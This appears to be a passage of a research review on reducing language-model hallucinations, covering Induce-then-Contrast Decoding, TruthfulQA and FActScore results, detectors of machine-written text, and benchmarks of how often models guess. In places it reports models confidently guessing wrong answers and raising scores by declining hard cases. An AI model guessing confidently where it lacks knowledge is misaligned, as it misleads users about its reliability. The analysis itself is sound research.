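Some methods change how the model picks tokens. Context-aware decoding computes the probabilities twice, with and without a retrieved document, and favours tokens that the document made more likely. The team's Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD) compares the model with a copy deliberately made less truthful. Such methods are easy to add, but most need the model's token probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues note that many commercial models return only text.

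Another approach is to give the model outside information, either by adding search results to the question or by checking a finished answer against them and correcting it. This keeps answers current and lets users trace a claim to its source. But web pages can be wrong too, and a language model may have written them. Models sometimes ignore a retrieved document that contradicts what they learned in training, or miss evidence in the middle of a long one.

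Users can also estimate how unsure a model is by looking at its token probabilities, asking it for a confidence score, or asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. But probabilities are often unavailable, models tend to report too much confidence, and it is hard to judge automatically whether two long answers agree.

Two studies of models' internal activity suggest that models sometimes contain more accurate information than they express. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's internal activity and found that it could often tell whether a statement was true, including statements the model had produced itself. Li and colleagues (2023) located the components whose activity best separated true answers from false ones and shifted that activity while the model was generating text, which substantially improved its score on TruthfulQA. If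 models do contain this information, training might teach them to use it to decide when to abstain.

### Writing the truth and recognising it

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through the digestive system, but people have often written that a watermelon will grow in your stomach. A model that predicts human text well can therefore fail the test. Human raters gave each reply one of thirteen labels, and the researchers trained a smaller model to predict the raters' verdicts, which it did correctly 90–96% of the time.

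TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which the model only has to pick the true answer. Throughout the survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish generation tests, which measure whether a model writes true statements, from discrimination tests, which measure whether it can tell true statements from false ones. Discrimination is easier to score, but they say its relationship to generation is still unclear.

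The survey's table of scores, now of historical interest, includes two benchmarks that give opposite rankings of two models' truthfulness. On HaluEval, a discrimination test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.1% and Mistral 7B scored 78.3%. On TruthfulQA, Llama scored 34.8% and Mistral scored 52.3%. The comparison is rough, because the two tests also differ in subject matter and most models in the table have no TruthfulQA score.

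Hallucination can also depend on the language used. In July 2023 ChatGPT gave the correct 2020 population of Denver, 715,522, when the team asked in English. It gave one wrong figure when they asked in Chinese and another when they asked in English for an answer in Chinese. The model had the knowledge but did not use it reliably in a second language. The team list this among the open problems, along with false descriptions of images, errors by models that act as agents, and jailbreaks designed to make a model produce falsehoods.

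### How often models guess now

Newer tests distinguish not knowing an answer from guessing at one. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched its AA-Omniscience test, it argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to guess. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), reports a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

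The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. At their maximum effort settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed 50% of the time that month and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time in November.

Google's models have changed the most. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives earlier rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm replaced part of the question set in October, which may explain small differences between the old and new figures, including the apparent rise to 59%, but Google's fall from 88% to 4% is far too large to explain that way.

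A model with a low rate can still know less than one with a high rate. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%, but its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was only 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

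The ranking of the two depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable scores higher if there is no penalty, and Carbon scores 8 points higher if a wrong answer cancels a right one. Under Schulman's penalty of 4 for a plain wrong answer, Carbon would score about 40 per hundred questions and Fable about −20.

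## Experiments on reducing false statements and detecting machine-written text

Shi's group also ran experiments in 2023 and early 2024, most of them on false statements. The earliest was on detecting machine-written text. Such text is a hazard when checking answers against the web, according to the hallucination survey.

### Telling machine-written text from human writing

*MAGE* (2023), first titled *Deepfake Text Detection in the Wild*, is a benchmark for detectors, programs that label a text as human-written or machine-written. Earlier tests mostly covered one kind of writing or one model. The MAGE team, which included two interns at Tencent AI Lab, took human writing from ten datasets covering seven tasks, such as news, stories and scientific abstracts. They had 27 models write counterparts, often by continuing the first 30 words of the human text. The full set contains 447,674 texts,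 according to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detection.

Linguistics students did only slightly better than chance at telling machine-written text from human text. Their average recall, the mean of the percentages of human and machine texts they labelled correctly, was 54.5%, while guessing would score 50%. The best detector was Longformer, a 2020 language model that the team trained on labelled examples. The table shows its results in the eight test settings, roughly in order of difficulty.

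| Test setting | Human texts labelled correctly | Machine texts labelled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, one model | 97.3% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| All datasets, one family of models | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| One dataset, all models | 89.8% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| All datasets, all models | 82.8% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Models not seen in training | 83.3% | 89.9% | 86.6% |
| Datasets not seen in training | 38.1% | 98.8% | 68.4% |
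| New datasets and a new model (GPT-4) | 52.5% | 99.1% | 75.8% |
| The same, with every sentence paraphrased | 52.2% | 81.7% | 66.9% |

On unfamiliar kinds of writing, the detector's errors were mostly human texts labeled as machine-written, which happened to 62% of the human texts. The team attributes this to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Machine-written text is more predictable on average, and the detector relies on this difference, so it mislabels plain, predictable human prose.

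Much of the problem was that the detector set the cut-off score between human and machine texts in the wrong place. It still gave a random machine text a higher score than a random human one about 93% of the time. When the team reset the cut-off using 0.1% of the data from the new datasets (four texts, in one case), the average rose from 68.4% to 81.8%. With an adjusted cut-off, the average for GPT-4's texts rose to 86.5%.

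That last figure is the detector's average accuracy across machine and human texts, though the paper's abstract presents it as the share of machine texts the detector can identify. The detector caught 84.1% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the human ones. If a teacher ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, it would flag about 84 of the machine-written essays and about 101 of the others, so more than half of the flagged essays would be human-written.

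Paraphrasing reduced the detector's accuracy more. After GPT-3.5 reworded each sentence, the adjusted detector caught only 37% of the machine texts. This result depends partly on labelling, because the team also reworded human texts and counted them as machine-written. A reader who still considers those texts human would score the detector differently.

Later work supports the finding about the cut-off. *DeBERTa-ConPara* describes human and machine style as harder to tell apart in MAGE than in the benchmarks HC3 Plus and M4, and says MAGE is especially hard for a detector that must use one fixed cut-off. MAGE compared four automatic detectors and one kind of attack, while *MGTEVAL* (2026) presents a platform that runs 26 detectors and 12 attacks under one procedure. The newest model in MAGE is GPT-4, so the benchmark's percentages may not hold for text from current models.

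### How Induce-then-Contrast Decoding works

The group's main attempt to reduce false statements was Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD), which changes how a model chooses its next token. It builds on an idea from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to make text more coherent by favouring tokens that a large model rated much more highly than a small one did. The small model served as an example of what to avoid. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to factual accuracy by comparing a model's final layer with its earlier layers.

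In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (2025, first posted in December 2023), Zhang, Cui and colleagues instead trained the weak model to make false statements. Shi is the last of the four authors. They had ChatGPT rewrite true statements as fluent false ones, for example by moving a conference from Bangkok to Singapore, and fine-tuned a model on these. For their question-answering test, they used 10,000 false answers from an existing dataset, HaluEval. For biographies, they used 3,500 from Wikipedia in which ChatGPT had altered the facts. The resulting model writes much as before but is more likely to make things up.

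At each step, both models read the text so far, and every candidate token i gets the score

F(i) = β log p(i) − log q(i)

Here p(i) is the probability the original model gives the token, q(i) is the probability the weakened copy gives it, and β is a positive number that sets how heavily the original model's probability counts. The program then turns these scores into probabilities in the usual way.

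Suppose the original model gives a false name a probability of 0.5 and the true name 0.4, so it would normally write the false one. The copy gives them 0.8 and 0.1. With β = 1, the formula amounts to dividing the original's probability by the copy's, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the false name and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the true one. The scores are the logarithms of these ratios, about −0.47 and 1.39. If these were the only candidates, the true name would have a probability of about 86%. With β = 2, the original's probabilities are squared before the division, and the true name gets about 84%.

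Division can also favour nonsense. If the original gives some irrelevant token a probability of 0.001 and the copy gives it 0.00001, the ratio is 100 and the token beats both names. ICD therefore considers only tokens that satisfy

p(i) ≥ α × max p

where max p is the probability of the original model's favourite token and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a token in this example needs a probability of at least 0.05, so the irrelevant one is out. (The published formula applies the rule to the model's raw scores, but the explanation beside it is in terms of probabilities, as here.)

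ICD corrects the original's mistake only if the copy exaggerates it. If the copy prefers some third name and gives the true and false names 0.3 each, the ratios are 1.67 for the false name and 1.33 for the true one, so ICD still picks the false name. ICD can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the original gives the true name 0.6 and the false one 0.3, while the copy still favors the true name and gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the ratios are 0.75 for the true name and 3 for the false one, so ICD picks the false name.

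### What ICD achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested ICD on FActScore and on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. *FActScore* (2023) describes a test that splits a model's text, here a biography, into single claims and reports the percentage that a reference source supports. The TruthfulQA column gives MC1, the strictest common score, which is the share of questions on which the model rates the best true answer above every false one.

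| Model and method | TruthfulQA (MC1) | People it wrote about | Claims per biography | Claims supported (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 37.6% | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% |
| with inference-time intervention | 37.0% | 41.9% | 40.8 | 62.4% |
| with DoLa | 33.0% | 40.7% | 48.7 | 61.3% |
| with ICD | 46.3% | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 37.7% | 50.5% | 42.8 | 64.4% |
| 70B contrasted with 7B | 33.7% | 62.2% | 48.7 | 60.3% |

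Inference-time intervention, a method from the survey, shifts a model's internal activity towards true answers. ICD was the only method that improved both results. It also worked on other models, and the largest gain was for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose score rose from 39.1% to 58.5%.

About half of Llama's gain on TruthfulQA may not come from training a model on falsehoods. The "copy" of Llama2-7B-Chat started from Llama2-7B-Base, the version before instruction tuning and RLHF, which is less truthful to begin with. Contrasting the chat model with this base model, without any fine-tuning on false answers, raised the score to 41.8%. Fine-tuning the base model on 1,000 false answers gave a lower score of 39.1%, while using 10,000 gave 46.3%.

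According to the abstract, ICD brought Llama2-7B-Chat level with ChatGPT and Mistral-7B-Instruct level with GPT-4 on TruthfulQA. The scores support this, at 46 against 47 for the first pair and 59 each for the second. But this version of the test measures only whether a model can recognize true answers, not write them, and it covers only misconceptions. ICD makes a model less likely to favor popular falsehoods but doesn't add knowledge. Llama2-7B-Chat scored 46.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 46.0% with ICD. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024), another paper from the lab, reports scores on questions from the same set of 82% for GPT-4 and 60% for Mistral 7B before instruction tuning. A Mistral model that ties with GPT-4 on TruthfulQA is still likely to get far more ordinary facts wrong than GPT-4 does.

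The FActScore result is a better test of writing, and the gain there is small. The averages imply about 16.5 unsupported claims per biography without ICD and 15.7 with it. The model wrote about only around 180 of the 500 people in the test, so the difference could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 80 pairs of biographies, GPT-4 judged the ICD version more factual in 32 and less factual in 17, with 31 ties.

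FActScore also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Llama2-7B-Chat with ICD had a higher share of supported claims than the 70B model, but it wrote about 36% of the people, while the 70B model wrote about 50.5%. The score doesn't distinguish trivial errors from serious ones, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the equal weighting of claims among its assumptions.

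### What ICD costs and where it can run

Running a second model roughly doubles the computation. Zhang and colleagues write that ICD does not slow a model down, because the two models can run in parallel, but they also list a 1.6-fold increase in response time among its limitations. A smaller second model reduces the extra computation. With a 1.3-billion-parameter second model, Llama2-7B-Chat reached 43.0% on TruthfulQA, which keeps about 60% of the gain. Memory is a lesser problem, because the team fine-tuned only a small set of added weights.

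Like most methods of this kind, ICD needs the model's token probabilities, since its formula uses p(i) and q(i) at every step. An outside developer therefore could not use it on a commercial model that returns only text, though the model's owner could. Zhang and colleagues leave such models to future work.

### Later tests of ICD and related methods

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, object that a copy trained on a fixed set of false answers learns only those kinds of error. They instead trained the weak copy on true answers but gave less weight to the words that state the fact, so that its errors were not limited to preset kinds. Their method scored 41.9% on TruthfulQA's MC1 and 68.1% on FActScore.

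They list ICD at 40.5% on MC1, below the original 46.3%, without explaining the difference. The lower figure would reduce ICD's gain from 8.7 points to 2.9. Their ICD results on TruthfulQA's two looser scores are close to the original ones, and their FActScore results are identical, which suggests that they copied at least some of the original results. It is therefore unclear whether the lower figure comes from a failed replication.

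One of their experiments makes it less certain that induced falsehoods cause the improvement. When they set the pressure against true answers to zero, the weak model behaves, by their account, like an ordinary one. Contrasting with it still raised the average of the three TruthfulQA scores from 40.1 to 49.8, about three-quarters of the gain achieved by their best result, 53.2. Together with the original base-model result, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from contrasting a chat model with almost any less polished related model.

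The most serious criticism is that ICD makes models worse at using information in the prompt. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) put altered facts in the prompt, such as that the official language of the United States is German, and asked questions whose answers depended on them. With ten worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, Llama2-7B-Chat answered 82.5% correctly without ICD and 60.5% with it. DoLa and inference-time intervention caused similar drops.

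ICD's design partly explains this. The copy has been trained to produce false statements, so the contrast penalises the altered facts, which are false. Most documents that a search engine supplies are true, so the test probably overstates the harm in ordinary use. The risk is greatest when a document corrects something the model learned long ago, and such corrections are one of the main reasons to give a model search results.

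Bi and colleagues also report results for Llama2-13B-Chat that show how FActScore can be misleading. ICD raised the share of the model's claims that were supported from 52.5% to 59.5%, but the share of people the model wrote about fell from 77% to 47%. Some of the improvement may come from the model declining to write about the harder cases.

Related methods have had mixed results on open-ended writing. Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised the TruthfulQA scores of LLaMA models by 12 to 17 points. But when *Integrative Decoding* (2024) tested DoLa with Llama 2 on written answers to the same benchmark, the share of truthful answers fell from 50.7% to 49.5%, and accuracy on biographies fell slightly. *HICD* (2025) creates the weak model without training, by blurring the attention of selected components, and is competitive on TruthfulQA. Much of this research still relies on the multiple-choice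 version of TruthfulQA and on small, old models. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B.

Research on models that read images raises a broader doubt about contrastive decoding. Several of these papers test a method called ICD, which *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) describes as Instruction Contrastive Decoding. This is a different method, which gets its bad predictions by adding a misleading prefix to the instruction. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the gains in free writing entirely to the rule that excludes implausible tokens, which pushes the model towards always taking its most likely token. *CONCOR* (2026) reports that such methods differ widely in whether they correct errors without adding new ones.

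The first explanation can't account for the Tencent team's result on TruthfulQA, because the team turned the rule off there by setting α to 0, and their baseline already took the most likely token. The second finding is more relevant, because the formula can turn right answers into wrong ones, and an overall score does not show how often that happens.

### Training examples that exceed what a model knows

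Zhang and colleagues also tried an alternative to ICD, fine-tuning Llama2-7B-Chat on 3,500 true biographies. The model then wrote biographies for 99.5% of the people in the test, up from 37.5%, but the share of supported claims fell from 63.8% to 28.7%. The survey attributes this overconfidence to training examples that contain facts unfamiliar to the model.

*Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), another paper with Shi as last author, presents knowledge consistent alignment, a method for finding such examples before training starts. GPT-3.5 first decides whether an instruction requires factual knowledge. If it does, GPT-3.5 writes a short reference passage and three multiple-choice questions about it. The model to be trained then answers the questions, and if it gets any wrong, the method treats the example as beyond the model's knowledge.

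The team tried three ways of handling the flagged examples. They added the reference passage to the instruction ("open-book"), removed the example, or replaced its answer with a statement that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. They trained four models on 70,000 instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table gives the results for Llama-2 7B. The hallucination rate is the share of answers, excluding refusals, that contain a false claim.

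| Treatment of flagged examples | Hallucination rate, general instructions | Hallucination rate, TruthfulQA | Helpfulness on TruthfulQA (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 63.8% | 6.93 |
| Open-book | 31.7% | 59.0% | 6.87 |
| Removed | 31.0% | 54.3% | 6.92 |
| Replaced by a refusal | 31.1% | 49.2% | 4.95 |

Removing the examples seems to offer the best trade-off, since it reduced hallucination on TruthfulQA by almost ten points without making the model less helpful. But on general instructions, none of the treatments made much difference to this model.

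Refusals are harder to assess, because a model that declines hard questions is scored only on the easier ones unless every question is counted. The refusal-trained Llama-2 7B declined 36% of the TruthfulQA questions and gave hallucinated answers to about 31% of all questions, compared with 64% after ordinary training. The share of sound answers fell only from 36% to 32%, so the model had mostly learned to decline questions it would have got wrong. However, the test used a sample of just 100 questions, and GPT-4 judged the model much less helpful.

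The same treatment made a weaker model, Pythia 7B, decline 95% of the questions. Pythia had learned less in pretraining, so it had many more flagged examples. Its apparent improvement on TruthfulQA, from 85% to 60%, is based on about five answers.

Knowledge consistent alignment addresses the survey's objection that human annotators don't know where a model's knowledge ends. However, it uses GPT-3.5 instead of annotators, and any mistake in GPT-3.5's reference passage carries over into the exam. Multiple choice is also a lenient test, because a model may recognise a fact it could not produce unprompted.

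The uncertainty benchmark by Ye and colleagues measures how unsure nine series of open models are on five tasks. For each multiple-choice question, they calculated a set of options large enough to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. A larger set means the model is less certain. Their main finding is that a more accurate model can also be less certain, but the evidence is sometimes weak. In choosing replies for a dialogue, InternLM-7B was 19 percentage points more accurate than MPT-7B, but its average set was only 0.04 options larger.
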